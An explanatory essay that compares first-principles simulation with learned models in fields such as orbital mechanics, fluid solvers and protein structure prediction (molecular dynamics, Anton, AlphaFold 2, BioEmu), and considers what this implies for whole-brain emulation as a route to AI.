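# Why learned models overtook first-principles simulation in scientific prediction, and what this implies for brain emulation as a path to AI

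## Two ways to predict a physical system

Scientists predict the behaviour of physical systems in two main ways. In first-principles simulation, they write equations for the system's parts and compute forward from a starting state in small time steps. In learned approximation, they collect many examples of inputs and outcomes, then adjust the parameters of a general-purpose model, now usually a neural network, until it predicts the outcomes from the inputs. For decades, simulation was the ambitious way to predict a protein, the weather or a brain. In several fields, learned models now predict better, or nearly as well with far less computing. This shift also bears on how advanced artificial intelligence might arrive. One proposed route, whole-brain emulation (WBE), would simulate a human brain from a scan of its structure and rules for how its parts behave, whereas today's AI systems are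 learned models.

### An orbit computed and an orbit fitted

A planet orbiting a star is about the simplest case for comparing the two. Newton's law gives the planet's acceleration towards the star as GM/r², where M is the star's mass, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A simulation starts with the planet's position and velocity, calculates the acceleration, updates the velocity and then the position, and repeats. These steps produce an elliptical orbit even though the program contains no rule that orbits are ellipses. To include a second star, the programmer adds a second force.

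Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, instead learned from data. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, on ten million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different simulated solar system. The network's predictions for systems it had not seen reached an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. The researchers then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, most of them nested sines and cosines. None was Newton's law, although every orbit in the training data came from Newton's equations. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities did recover the law.

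The network failed partly because of its design. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that the original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate bins and had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. They used continuous coordinates, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network received. A network given only the last two positions encoded the gravitational force almost exactly in its internal activity, while one given a hundred encoded the dimensions of the ellipse and encoded the force only roughly. The network with the longer memory still predicted better, despite its less accurate account of the mechanism, because an ellipse fitted to many points suffers less from noise than a force calculated from two.

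### First principles as a matter of degree

Even Newton's law contains a measured constant, and larger simulations contain many more. Molecular dynamics (MD) computes the forces on every atom in a molecule and moves the atoms in steps of about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. It calculates these forces with a force field, an approximate formula whose constants chemists fit to experiments and quantum-mechanical calculations. Weather models solve the equations of air movement on a grid whose cells are usually larger than individual clouds, so modellers represent clouds by simplified formulas with tuned constants.

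Neuron models also rely on fitted parameters. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the technical roadmap for brain emulation, observes that biologically detailed models often have many free parameters. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), modellers tune these until the model reproduces the firing rates, spike timing and responses to disturbance that experimenters have recorded. Where recordings are missing, modellers must infer the values from anatomy, which leaves many of them undetermined.

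A useful way to compare models is by which parts are fitted and how much of the calculation those parts do. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods for solving the equations of heat, flow and waves along these lines. At one end, a conventional solver does the whole calculation. Hybrid models combine equations with learned parts in different ways. Some keep the equations and the time-stepping but use a network for one piece, such as a correction for what a coarse grid misses. The atmospheric model NeuralGCM is of this kind. Others start from a network and penalise it during training whenever its output violates the equations. At the far end, a network replaces the whole calculation, either by stepping forward from its own previous outputs or by predicting the answer directly.

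Huang and colleagues find the best evidence for hybrids that keep a stable conventional solver and learn a local correction. Engineers can still check whether such a model conserves the quantities it should and stays numerically stable, so its failures tend to be noticeable. Huang and colleagues do not consider a hybrid safe merely because it includes some physics.

### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom draw a distinction that cuts across this spectrum. A simulation, as they use the word, mimics a system's outward results. An emulation mimics its internal causal dynamics, at some suitable level of description. A footnote makes this exact. Let the system have a state x(t), inputs I and outputs O(t), with

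x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

The model has its own state X(t), its own rule F and its own read-out G:

X(t+1) = F(I, X(t)) and O(t) = G(X(t)).

The model simulates the system if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the system if F = f as well, up to a bijective transformation of X(t), meaning a reversible relabelling of states. This second condition excludes a model whose outputs match only because of how G derives them from the state.

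The "suitable level" determines what an emulation can leave out. Software that emulates an old computer reproduces the bits in memory and the operations on them, but ignores the currents in the circuits. A brain emulation would likewise leave out whatever does not affect the brain's functioning. Chaos is another difficulty, because two copies of a chaotic system that start almost identical soon diverge. By the strict definition, then, nothing simulates such a system for long, and the brain is probably one. For chaotic systems, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, that the model's error should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the model does something the original might well have done.

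For an undisturbed orbit, the ellipse and the planet's place on it can be converted exactly into position and velocity, and back again. A model that tracked the ellipse perfectly would therefore satisfy F = f under a relabelling, and would also count as an emulation. If an input arrives, such as the pull of a passing star, Newton's rule can include the new force as another term, but a rule that only continues the old ellipse has no term for it, so F no longer equals f.

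Zanichelli and colleagues give the human example of a language model trained on one person's diary. The model might reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary holds too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it.

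Other fields use nearly the opposite vocabulary. *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* (Schmidt, Benson and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines emulation as reproducing the behaviour of complex models "via simpler approaches". Many climate emulators predict statistics such as the spread of regional temperatures, and *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* (2025) notes that they are typically not designed to reproduce the climate's dynamics. Chemists use the word in a similar way. *Scalable emulation of protein equilibrium ensembles with BioEmu* (Murad and Noé) presents a network that generates samples of a protein's possible shapes, and Noé describes emulators as deep-learning models that behave like simulators but run much faster. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, these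 climate and protein models are simulations, while a first-principles simulation that closely follows the real dynamics is nearly an emulation. From here on, "emulation" has only Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, and "learned approximation" means a fitted stand-in, even one that its developers call an emulator.

### Scale separation

Astronomers don't compute a planet's orbit from the motion of its atoms, because that motion makes no difference to the orbit. This is an example of scale separation, which means that a system's large-scale behaviour can be predicted without tracking the smaller scales. Sandberg and Bostrom explain that this can happen when different aspects of a system operate at sizes, energies or speeds orders of magnitude apart. They give the example of a laser, in which atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field, yet a model that contains only the growth and decay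 of the laser's large-scale modes predicts its output accurately.

Their counterexample is turbulence, in which large eddies transfer energy to small ones, which in turn affect the large ones. They overstate the case when they write that, without scale separation, large-scale prediction is impossible unless one simulates the entire microscale. Huang and colleagues cite work on two-dimensional turbulence in which a coarse solver assisted by a neural network matched finer-grained solvers with much less computation. The network had learned from earlier simulations how the small eddies affect the larger flow. Without scale separation, a modeller still has to account for the small scales, but may not have to compute them afresh every time, at least for flows that resemble the training examples.

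Sandberg and Bostrom assume that a brain emulation can ignore all detail below some level between atoms and whole brain regions. That level might be the synapse, where a simple rule might replace the chemistry. They accept that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

### What training buys

A simulation costs about the same on its thousandth run as on its first. A learned model has most of its cost at the start, in gathering data and fitting, and each later prediction is cheap. *FloeNet* (2026), which presents a learned model of sea ice, remarks that such models run quickly even on a home computer, so that a user can carry out hundreds or thousands more experiments than a traditional climate model allows. Whether the bargain is a good one depends on how many predictions the user needs. The break-even number is

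n = training cost / (simulation cost per run − learned cost per run).

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a simulation costs $100 a run and the learned model $1. Producing the training data takes 1,000 simulations, or $100,000, and fitting the network costs another $50,000. The break-even point is then n = 150,000 / 99, or about 1,515 runs. Simulation is cheaper for 200 predictions, and the network is cheaper for a million. Cutting the network's cost to 10 cents a prediction lowers n only to about 1,502.

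The invented case follows a rule that Huang and colleagues derive. If each training example takes at least as much compute as the simulation the model is meant to replace, the break-even number always exceeds the number of training examples. A model of contact between rough surfaces, in *Data-Driven Surrogate Modeling Techniques to Predict the Effective Contact Area* (2025), was almost exactly at that limit. It was trained on 15,878 simulations and broke even after about 15,893 runs. Speed-ups per query can therefore mislead. In one well-known fluid-flow application that Huang and colleagues re-examined, a network ran 440 times faster than the solver on each query, but the whole job of 30,000 queries was only about 1.5 times faster once data generation and training were included. A model with a modest speed-up can break even sooner if training takes little compute. *Accelerating Kinetic Fokker-Planck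 Simulations via a GPU-Native Deep Neural Network Surrogate* (2026) reports a gas-flow model that was only 1.2 times faster than the original but broke even after about 26 runs.

According to *Breakeven complexity* (Zhang, Marwah and colleagues, 2026), the formula must also use the cheapest simulation that is as accurate as the learned model, since a user who can tolerate the network's errors could also run the equations on a coarser grid. If a coarse run in the invented example cost $5, n would rise to 37,500, and at $1 the network would never pay for itself. Zhang and colleagues found break-even numbers in the hundreds of thousands for simple textbook equations, but typically only a few thousand for harder flows past obstacles, because the cost of simulating had grown much faster than the cost of running the network. This favours learned models where simulation is most expensive, which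 is also where scientists most want an alternative. If others have already gathered the training data for their own purposes, the largest cost may disappear.

### Four senses of falling behind

A learned model can outperform simulation in accuracy, computational efficiency, the range of questions it can answer, or reliability on unfamiliar cases. An advantage in one of these is poor evidence of an advantage in the others.

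Accuracy means how closely predictions match what happens, on cases not used in fitting. A learned model's accuracy depends heavily on where its training data came from. Schmidt and colleagues note that a network trained to copy a climate model also copies its biases, so it has little chance of being closer to the real climate than the model is. A network trained on measurements doesn't have this limit, and can in principle be more accurate than the best equations available.

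Claims about how much computation a method needs should use the formula above, with equal accuracy, training included, and the number of predictions stated. Without those conditions, "a thousand times faster" describes only one term in the sum.

Simulations have usually kept an advantage in the range of questions they can help answer. A simulated orbit gives the planet's speed, its energy and the force on it, and the programmer can halve the star's mass and run it again. A fitted model returns only the quantities it was fitted to return. *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* observes that most existing models of how human influence changes the climate cover one or two variables at a time, a small part of what a full climate model computes.

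In the benchmarks that Huang and colleagues reviewed, learned solvers did consistently worse out of distribution, when the boundaries, geometry or grid resolution differed from those in the training data. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model that has the mechanism right can handle radically new cases, but they did not test this. Models built from equations can also fail in new conditions, because constants tuned under one set of conditions may be wrong under another. Physical knowledge seems to help learned models in at least some cases. The sea-ice model in *FloeNet* became more accurate in colder and warmer climates after its makers built in their understanding of how ice behaves.

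## Protein structure: molecular dynamics and AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, which come in 20 kinds. Most proteins work only once they have folded into a particular compact shape. *Protein folds vs. protein folding* (Chen, Hassan and colleagues, 2022) recounts how, about sixty years ago, Christian Anfinsen and Edgar Haber showed that a purified enzyme, ribonuclease, can fold in salty water without the rest of the cell. The sequence of residues must therefore contain enough information to determine the shape. Structure prediction means working out that shape from the sequence, ideally down to the position of every atom. Measuring a single protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years.

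In 1968 Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein can't find its shape by trying every possibility. If each residue in a chain of 100 could sit in five positions relative to its neighbour, the chain would have 5¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 10⁷⁰. Trying them all at 10¹¹ shapes a second would take a few times 10⁵¹ years. The review *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (2021) gives a similar figure, about 10⁵² years, and notes that most single-domain proteins fold in milliseconds to seconds. Levinthal proposed that folding follows restricted pathways. Later researchers described the process as a funnel, in which the energy tends to fall as the chain approaches its folded shape, so the chain can reach that shape from almost any starting point.

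A computer can't search all the possible shapes either. It can simulate the folding by calculating the physical forces on the chain, or it can predict the final shape from other evidence.

### One step of molecular dynamics

A molecular dynamics simulation starts with a position and a velocity for every atom in the protein and, usually, in the water around it. The force field gives the potential energy U of the whole arrangement. In simplified form,

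U = Σ k(b − b₀)² + Σ h(θ − θ₀)² + Σ T(φ) + Σ (A/r¹² − B/r⁶ + Cq₁q₂/r).

The first two sums treat each chemical bond, and each angle between neighbouring bonds, as a spring with a preferred length b₀ or angle θ₀. T(φ) is the energy of twisting the chain about a bond by an angle φ. The last sum covers pairs of atoms not bonded to each other, a distance r apart. These atoms repel at short range, attract weakly a little further out, and also attract or repel according to their electric charges, q₁ and q₂. The force field's fitted constants include k, h, A, B and C.

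The force on an atom is the downhill slope of this energy, F = −dU/dx. As in the simulated orbit, the program converts the force into an acceleration, a = F/m, and updates the velocity and then the position:

v_new = v + aΔt and x_new = x + v_newΔt.

The time step Δt is typically about 2 femtoseconds. It has to be this short because the fastest bonds vibrate about once every ten femtoseconds, and with longer steps, as Brini, Simmerling and Dill explain in *Protein storytelling through physics* (2020), the motion would no longer obey Newton's laws. In 2 femtoseconds a carbon atom at room temperature moves about 0.016 ångströms, roughly a hundredth of its own width. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre.)

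One millisecond of folding therefore takes 10⁻³ / (2 × 10⁻¹⁵) = 5 × 10¹¹ steps, or 500 billion. The computer scientist David Shaw recalled in a talk, reported by The Next Platform (2023), that the fastest supercomputers of 2008 could simulate about a tenth of a microsecond a day. At that speed, a millisecond would take 10,000 days, or 27 years. Adding processors helps only up to a point, because each step depends on the result of the one before.

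### Folding@home and Anton

Folding@home, which began at Stanford University, used volunteers' home computers. Pande, its founder, described the aim as using tens of thousands of processors connected by little more than modems. Many short simulations can replace a long one because a small protein spends most of its folding time unfolded, until a chance movement lets it fold. If a protein takes 10 microseconds on average to fold, but the change to the folded shape is quick once it starts, a run of 0.1 microseconds has about a 1% chance of catching that change, so 10,000 runs should catch it about 100 times. Researchers can then combine the runs in a Markov state model, which lists the probability of moving from each group of shapes to each other group in a fixed time. According to Brini and colleagues, such models work best when folding has a few dominant routes. *Atomistic folding simulations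 of the five-helix bundle protein λ(6−85)* (2011), a paper on the project's website, presents an atom-by-atom model of how a protein of 80 residues folds.

Shaw's company, D. E. Shaw Research, instead built Anton, a computer that calculated each simulation step faster. It had 512 custom chips, with most of their area devoted to the most computationally demanding parts of the calculation. Anton ran about 100 times faster than the best general-purpose machines, which cut the time needed to simulate a millisecond from 27 years to about 100 days.

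Shaw, Maragakis and colleagues (2010), in *Atomic-level characterization of the structural dynamics of proteins*, used Anton to fold two small proteins from fully extended chains. One was FiP35, which other researchers had failed to fold in a 10-microsecond simulation that took more than three months of supercomputer time. Later work traced that failure to the force field. With a modified force field, FiP35 folded after 38 microseconds and the other protein, villin, after 68. Both ended with a root-mean-square deviation of about 1 Å from the structures found by experiment. This is the square root of the average squared distance between matching atoms when the two structures are overlaid. In two further runs of 100 microseconds each, FiP35 folded and unfolded repeatedly, with an average folding time of 10 microseconds, compared with 14 in experiments. However, even with the modified force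 field, the simulated protein melted at a temperature about 40 degrees too high.

A year later, *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold* (Lindorff-Larsen, Piana and colleagues, 2011) extended this to 12 proteins of 10 to 80 residues, using one force field for all of them. Each run lasted between 100 microseconds and 1 millisecond, and the runs totaled about 8 milliseconds, with more than 400 folding or unfolding events. For 8 of the 12 proteins, the typical folded structure was within 2 Å of the experimental one. One protein on the original list did not stay folded in the simulation, so the researchers replaced it with a relative of the same overall shape. Even so, this was strong evidence that a general formula for the physical forces could produce correct folds from sequence for several kinds of protein.

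The proteins were also about the most favourable the researchers could have chosen, because all were small and folded unusually fast. Simulating a protein that takes a full second to fold requires 5 × 10¹⁴ steps, which would have taken the first Anton about 270 years. Anton 2, which appeared in 2013, was about ten times faster and would still have taken 27 years.

### Errors in the force field

In 2012, Raval, Piana and colleagues, also at D. E. Shaw Research, concluded that simulation was limited mainly by the accuracy of the force field, rather than by computing power. They took approximate structures of 24 proteins from CASP, a blind structure-prediction competition held every two years, and simulated each for at least 100 microseconds with a force field that had already been used to fold small proteins. With accurate forces and enough time, the models should have moved towards the true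 structures, but most drifted further away. The team reached its conclusion by comparing these runs with others that started from the true structures.

If the formula assigns the lowest free energy to the wrong shape, more computing only makes the simulation reach that shape more reliably. (Free energy depends on both a shape's energy and the number of ways its atoms can be arranged.) *Can molecular dynamics simulations improve the structural accuracy and virtual screening performance* describes the same drift in models of GPCRs, a family of receptors in cell membranes, but attributes it to a mixture of short runs, force-field error and uncertainty in the experimental structures.

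Later evidence was more favorable to the force fields. Heo and Feig (2018), in *Experimental accuracy in protein structure refinement via molecular dynamics simulations*, studied eight proteins with extensive simulations and a Markov state model. In every case the lowest free energy lay very close to the experimental structure. But the simulations struggled to reach that structure from an approximate model, because the energy landscape was rough and they got stuck. The two studies used different proteins, and force fields had improved in between, so both findings may be correct for the proteins tested. Together they suggest that inaccurate forces were only one of simulation's two problems, and that correcting them would still have left a search requiring a lot of computation.

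In November 2020, Brini and colleagues wrote that force fields were now accurate enough, and search methods fast enough, for physics-based modelling to compete in CASP. Within days, the organisers announced the results of that year's competition, CASP14, which a learned model had won by a wide margin.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

The winner was DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) describes a neural network that takes a protein's sequence and returns coordinates for all its atoms except hydrogen, without calculating a path from the unfolded chain to the folded one.

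Much of AlphaFold's evidence comes from evolution. If residue 12 of a protein is positively charged and touches the negatively charged residue 85, a mutation that reverses one charge may damage the protein unless another mutation reverses the other. Across hundreds of related proteins, positions 12 and 85 will then tend to change together, although they are far apart along the chain. This co-evolution suggests that the two residues touch.

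The clue can mislead, because two positions may also vary together when both touch a third. Before AlphaFold 2, researchers often separated direct from indirect links with a Potts model, which gives each possible sequence a probability

P ∝ exp(Σ hᵢ(aᵢ) + Σ Jᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)).

Here aᵢ is the amino acid at position i, hᵢ reflects how common each amino acid is at that position, and Jᵢⱼ is the direct coupling between positions i and j. A strong coupling suggests that the two positions are in contact in the folded protein. The first AlphaFold, which competed in 2018, passed these kinds of statistics to a neural network of the type used for images. The network predicted distances between residues, and a separate procedure adjusted the chain to fit them.

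AlphaFold 2 works directly on the related sequences, without the Potts model. Standard search software first finds these sequences in large databases and lines them up in a table, with a row for each protein and a column for each position. The team built one of the databases, which groups 2.2 billion sequences into 66 million families. The network can also use the structure of a related protein if that structure is known.

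The main part of the network, the Evoformer, has 48 blocks. It updates two tables, one for the aligned sequences and one with an entry for every pair of residues. It does much of this by attention, the operation at the heart of language models. Each entry produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The share of entry j's value that passes to entry i is

wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ),

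where q is a query, k is a key and the sum runs over all the entries that i can draw on. Training determines which queries match which keys. An entry can draw on a distant part of the chain as easily as on its neighbour, which suits proteins because residues far apart in the sequence often touch.

In each block, the network multiplies information from pairs of columns in the sequence table, adds up the results over all the sequences, and uses them to update the table of pairs. This works as a learned version of the co-evolution statistics. The table of pairs then influences attention among the sequences, so a guess about the structure can change how the network weighs the evolutionary evidence. Further updates enforce consistency among the pairs. If residue A is close to B, and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C, so the network updates each pair using the other two sides of the triangles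 it belongs to.

A second part, the structure module, turns the table of pairs into a three-dimensional shape. It treats each residue as a rigid body that can move and rotate. All the residues start at the same point with the same orientation, and eight rounds of updates move them into place. The links of the chain may break during these updates, which lets the network adjust every region at once. The network then feeds its results back in and repeats the whole calculation, for four passes in total. Finally, a conventional force field called Amber corrects bonds and clashing atoms, which makes the structure chemically plausible but doesn't improve its measured accuracy.

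DeepMind trained the network on structures deposited up to April 2018 in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of structures determined by laboratories. Training adjusted the network's parameters to reduce the error between the predicted and true positions of atoms. The network also had to fill in hidden entries in the table of sequences, and so learned how related proteins vary. The team then used a trained network to predict structures for about 356,000 further sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network on these and the PDB structures. The main training took about eleven days on 128 processor cores. Predicting a 384-residue protein then took about a minute on one graphics processor, excluding the database search and the final adjustment of the structure.

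### CASP14 and afterwards

CASP's organisers use structures that laboratories have recently determined but not yet published, so no team can have trained on the answers. The table compares AlphaFold 2 with the best of the other entries in 2020.

| CASP14 measure | AlphaFold 2 | Best other entry |
|---|---|---|
| Median error, backbone of the chain | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
| Median error, all atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |
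| Score summed over targets | 244.0 | 92.1 |

Jumper and colleagues report the two errors, and *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* gives the summed score. David Baker's group came second on that score. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide, so the typical backbone error was smaller than an atom. The errors in the table exclude the worst-fitting 5% of residues in each protein. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* gives a higher median backbone error, about 1.6 Å.

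CASP's main score, the global distance test, runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of residues in the right place. For the hardest category, proteins with no detectable resemblance to any known structure, the best median score was about 40 in 2016. The first AlphaFold raised it to 58.9 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 raised it to 87 in 2020. Jumper and colleagues then tested AlphaFold 2 on 3,144 newer protein chains that had no close match in the training data and found a median backbone error of 1.46 Å, so its accuracy extended beyond CASP's targets.

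The network depended on evolutionary evidence. Its accuracy fell substantially when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences, but having more than 100 improved it little. It did poorly on five of the roughly 100 targets in CASP14. Three of those five were parts of larger complexes, and the network was not given the other parts.

Single-chain prediction has become routine in the six years since CASP14. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have published more than 200 million predicted structures, covering nearly all the sequences in UniProt, a public catalogue of proteins. In 2026, a biologist can usually look up the likely shape of an ordinary protein. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind announced in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules. *AlphaFold and Protein Folding* (Bowman, 2024), published shortly before AlphaFold 3 appeared,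 listed large assemblies and non-protein components among the remaining weaknesses. Proteins that move between several shapes are even harder to predict, and simulation plays a larger part in work on them.

### "Halfway" between simulation and machine learning

John Jumper, who led the development of AlphaFold 2 and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it, started out in simulation. He worked at D. E. Shaw Research in Anton's early days and co-authored the 2010 paper on FiP35. When he left for graduate school, he lost access to the custom chips. He told the *Chicago Maroon*, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, that he had turned to algorithms and AI to replace them.

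In a 2025 lecture reported by Mihai in *Folding Into Greatness* (2025), Jumper attributed the weakness of simulation to accumulated error. Chemists simplify the equations of quantum mechanics, fit a force field to the simplified version and then use the force field to simulate molecules over time. Jumper said that three approximations in a row can't be expected to give an exact result.

Pure machine learning had a different problem, which was a shortage of data. Jumper told the *Maroon* that there were about 200,000 known structures, each of which had taken a PhD student about a year. That is a small dataset by the standards of machine learning. His team tried writing a simulation based on this limited data, but it did not predict well. In his view, the approach that succeeded was "halfway" between simulation and pure machine learning and worked better than either extreme.

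His Nobel lecture slides, *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction* (Jumper, 2024), show how the team arrived there. After the first AlphaFold, the team worked for a time without evolutionary data to learn how to build physics into a network. Around October 2018, it fed the first AlphaFold's distance predictions into an early structure module. The result scored about 2 points below the published system on the global distance test, but it suggested that one network could learn the whole task, from sequence data to coordinates. The team then redesigned how the network handled evolutionary data, and its results improved almost immediately.

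In the 2025 lecture, however, Jumper said that AlphaFold 2 had moved "entirely to the machine learning side of the fence". Both descriptions are fair if "halfway" refers to the network's design and Jumper's later remark refers to its calculation. The design uses the physical and geometric knowledge that a protein keeps its shape when it rotates, that distances must be consistent with one another, and that residues are rigid bodies in space. Jumper and colleagues say this knowledge lets the network learn far more from a limited archive. But the network contains no equation of motion, and a formula for the forces enters only when Amber refines the result. The network also places hydrogen bonds correctly without a rule for them. Judged by how much of the calculation is fitted, AlphaFold 2 is much nearer the learned end of the spectrum than "halfway" suggests.

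### Predicting folds and explaining folding

Chen and colleagues accept that AlphaFold predicts the structures of folded proteins, but deny that it predicts how proteins fold. They compare it to skipping to the last scene of a film, which shows how the story ends but not why. The proteins in the PDB have already folded, so a network can learn patterns from their structures without modeling the folding process. Chen and colleagues agree with Moore and others, who argue in a letter to *Science* that solving the protein-folding problem means predicting structures from the underlying physics and chemistry. Bowman, who directs Folding@home, also writes that AlphaFold doesn't provide the mechanism of folding.

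Bowman also observes that the field has long had two separate questions: what structure a sequence will adopt, and how the chain gets there. AlphaFold addresses the first, and its predictions are no worse for leaving the second unanswered. Moore's definition of "solving" requires a derivation from first principles, so a purely learned model could never meet it, however accurate. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* likens the network to a powerful new experimental technique, which is a more useful comparison because techniques such as X-ray crystallography don't explain folding either.

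Jumper and colleagues extracted 192 intermediate structures from a single AlphaFold prediction and found that they improved fairly smoothly. These structures are successive estimates of the final structure and can't substitute for a folding path. The procedure that produces them begins with every residue at the same point in space, which is impossible for a real chain.

AlphaFold does not simulate the forces that fold a protein, and this affects some of its predictions. It often returns the same structure for a protein before and after a single mutation, and it does poorly on proteins that switch between folds. It was trained to produce the structure that would most likely appear in the PDB, which is usually the shape a protein takes in a crystal. A correct model of the forces could in principle predict how a protein changes when its sequence or surroundings change.

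Researchers have already used simulation to answer some questions about the folding route. FiP35 contains two hairpins, places where the chain doubles back on itself, and the same one always formed first in Anton's runs. When Shaw and colleagues simulated each hairpin alone, the one that had formed first was folded 25% of the time and the other 4%, which probably explains the order. Of the 11 proteins whose routes Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues could analyse, 9 followed essentially one route, with minor variations, and 2 had distinct alternatives.

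Chen and colleagues expect a general theory to follow, much as Newton's laws followed Kepler's description of the planets' orbits. They argue that physics restricts the structures a small protein can form. Hen egg lysozyme, with 129 residues, has about ten segments, each of which could be a helix or a strand. That gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, basic scaffolds before counting the ways to connect the segments, far fewer than Levinthal's argument implies. The count doesn't explain how a particular sequence folds into one scaffold, and researchers have so far simulated that process mainly in small, fast-folding proteins. Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues caution that larger proteins, especially those with many strands, may fold by several quite different routes.

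## Protein motion and binding: simulations as training data

Folded proteins keep moving, and many need that motion to work. The enzyme adenylate kinase has two domains that close over the molecules it acts on and open again to release the products. Chakravarty, Miller and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding Protein Structure Prediction into Conformational State Space* that this closing determines how fast the reaction runs. A single structure can show the enzyme open or closed, but it can't show how much time the enzyme spends in each shape or how quickly it changes between them, and the enzyme's function depends on both.

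Rare shapes can matter too. Some proteins have cryptic pockets, hollows that open only occasionally but can hold a drug when they do. One such pocket led to the first approved drug against KRAS, a protein involved in many cancers. Other proteins switch between entirely different folds. The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* kills rival bacteria with a tiny puncturing device. As the device fires, a 163-residue segment of its tail changes from coiled helices to a prism of strands. Chakravarty and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 5% of the proteins in *E. coli* may switch folds.

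AlphaFold 2 was little help with these questions, because it was trained to predict a single structure for each sequence. Molecular dynamics could in principle answer all of them, since a long enough run passes through every shape and shows how long each one lasts. But according to Jing, Berger and Jaakkola (2025), in *AI-based Methods for Simulating, Sampling, and Predicting Protein Ensembles*, simulating even a few microseconds takes several days on a graphics processor, and many important changes take milliseconds.

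### What an error of 1 kcal/mol means

At equilibrium, the ratio of time a protein spends in shapes A and B depends on the difference in their free energies:

p_A / p_B = exp(−(F_A − F_B) / kT).

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 K, about room temperature, kT is 0.596 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), the usual unit in this field. A model that gets the free-energy difference wrong by 1 kcal/mol therefore gets the ratio wrong by a factor of exp(1/0.596), or about 5.

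Suppose an enzyme is open 90% of the time and closed 10%, a ratio of 9 to 1. If a model's estimate of the free energy difference between the two shapes is off by 1 kcal/mol, the predicted ratio becomes 48 to 1 or 1.7 to 1, depending on the direction of the error. The closed shape then appears 2% or 37% of the time. A model with errors this large can still find which shapes exist, but it can't reliably detect a mutation that doubles the share of one of them.

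### How BioEmu was trained

*Scalable emulation of protein equilibrium ensembles with generative deep learning* (Lewis, Hempel and colleagues, 2025) describes BioEmu, a Microsoft model that generates a protein's shapes directly, without simulating the motion between them. BioEmu processes the sequence once with AlphaFold 2's Evoformer, then builds each structure by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing it in 30 to 50 steps. Each sample starts from new noise, so it is independent of the last, whereas successive moments of a simulation are nearly identical. One graphics processor can produce 10,000 samples in minutes to a few hours.

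Training had three stages. The first used predicted structures from the AlphaFold database, arranged so that the network would associate a sequence with several shapes. The second used more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics simulations of thousands of small and medium-sized proteins. Many of these runs were too short to sample each shape in its proper proportion, so the researchers reweighted them with Markov state models or experimental data where they could.

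The last stage used about 500,000 laboratory measurements of stability, meaning how strongly a protein's folded state is favored over its unfolded one. These measurements don't include structures, so the researchers had the network generate rough samples in only eight steps, calculated the share that were folded, and adjusted the parameters to bring it closer to the measured share.

In a preliminary test, the team used simulations of 12 fast-folding proteins that Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues had run on Anton. The team trained the network on 11 of the proteins, predicted the twelfth, and repeated this until each protein had been held out once. The free-energy error averaged 0.74 kcal/mol and ranged from 0.30 to 1.63. Lewis and colleagues estimate that the original simulations would take between 2,000 and more than 100,000 hours on a graphics processor. The network needed about an hour at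 most. The full model's error on a separate set of simulated proteins was 0.9 kcal/mol.

The training simulations also took compute, but BioEmu may save an equal amount fairly quickly. Lewis and colleagues say that a thorough study of one protein often requires between 100 microseconds and 10 milliseconds of simulation, so the 200 milliseconds used for training equal between 20 and 2,000 such studies. If a millisecond of simulation takes about the same compute for every protein, BioEmu makes up for its training simulations after replacing that many studies. This estimate leaves out the compute for training the network and the work of measuring the stabilities, and it assumes that users can accept BioEmu's errors.

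### Independent tests of BioEmu

*Assessing the Performance of BioEmu in Understanding Protein Dynamics* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared BioEmu with simulations of 50 proteins that it had not been trained on. For 39 of them, BioEmu's predictions of which parts of the chain were flexible agreed well with the simulation. It also reproduced most of the contacts between residues and most of the correlated motions between distant parts of a protein.

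BioEmu did much worse on populations. Zha and colleagues tested it on three proteins with known cancer mutations, some of which drive the disease while others are harmless. The driver mutations should change the mix of shapes more, but BioEmu's samples did not separate the two groups. They also tested ten proteins that change shape when they bind another molecule. BioEmu found both shapes for nine of them, but its samples favoured the bound shape in all ten, although nothing was bound and the unbound shape should have been more stable.

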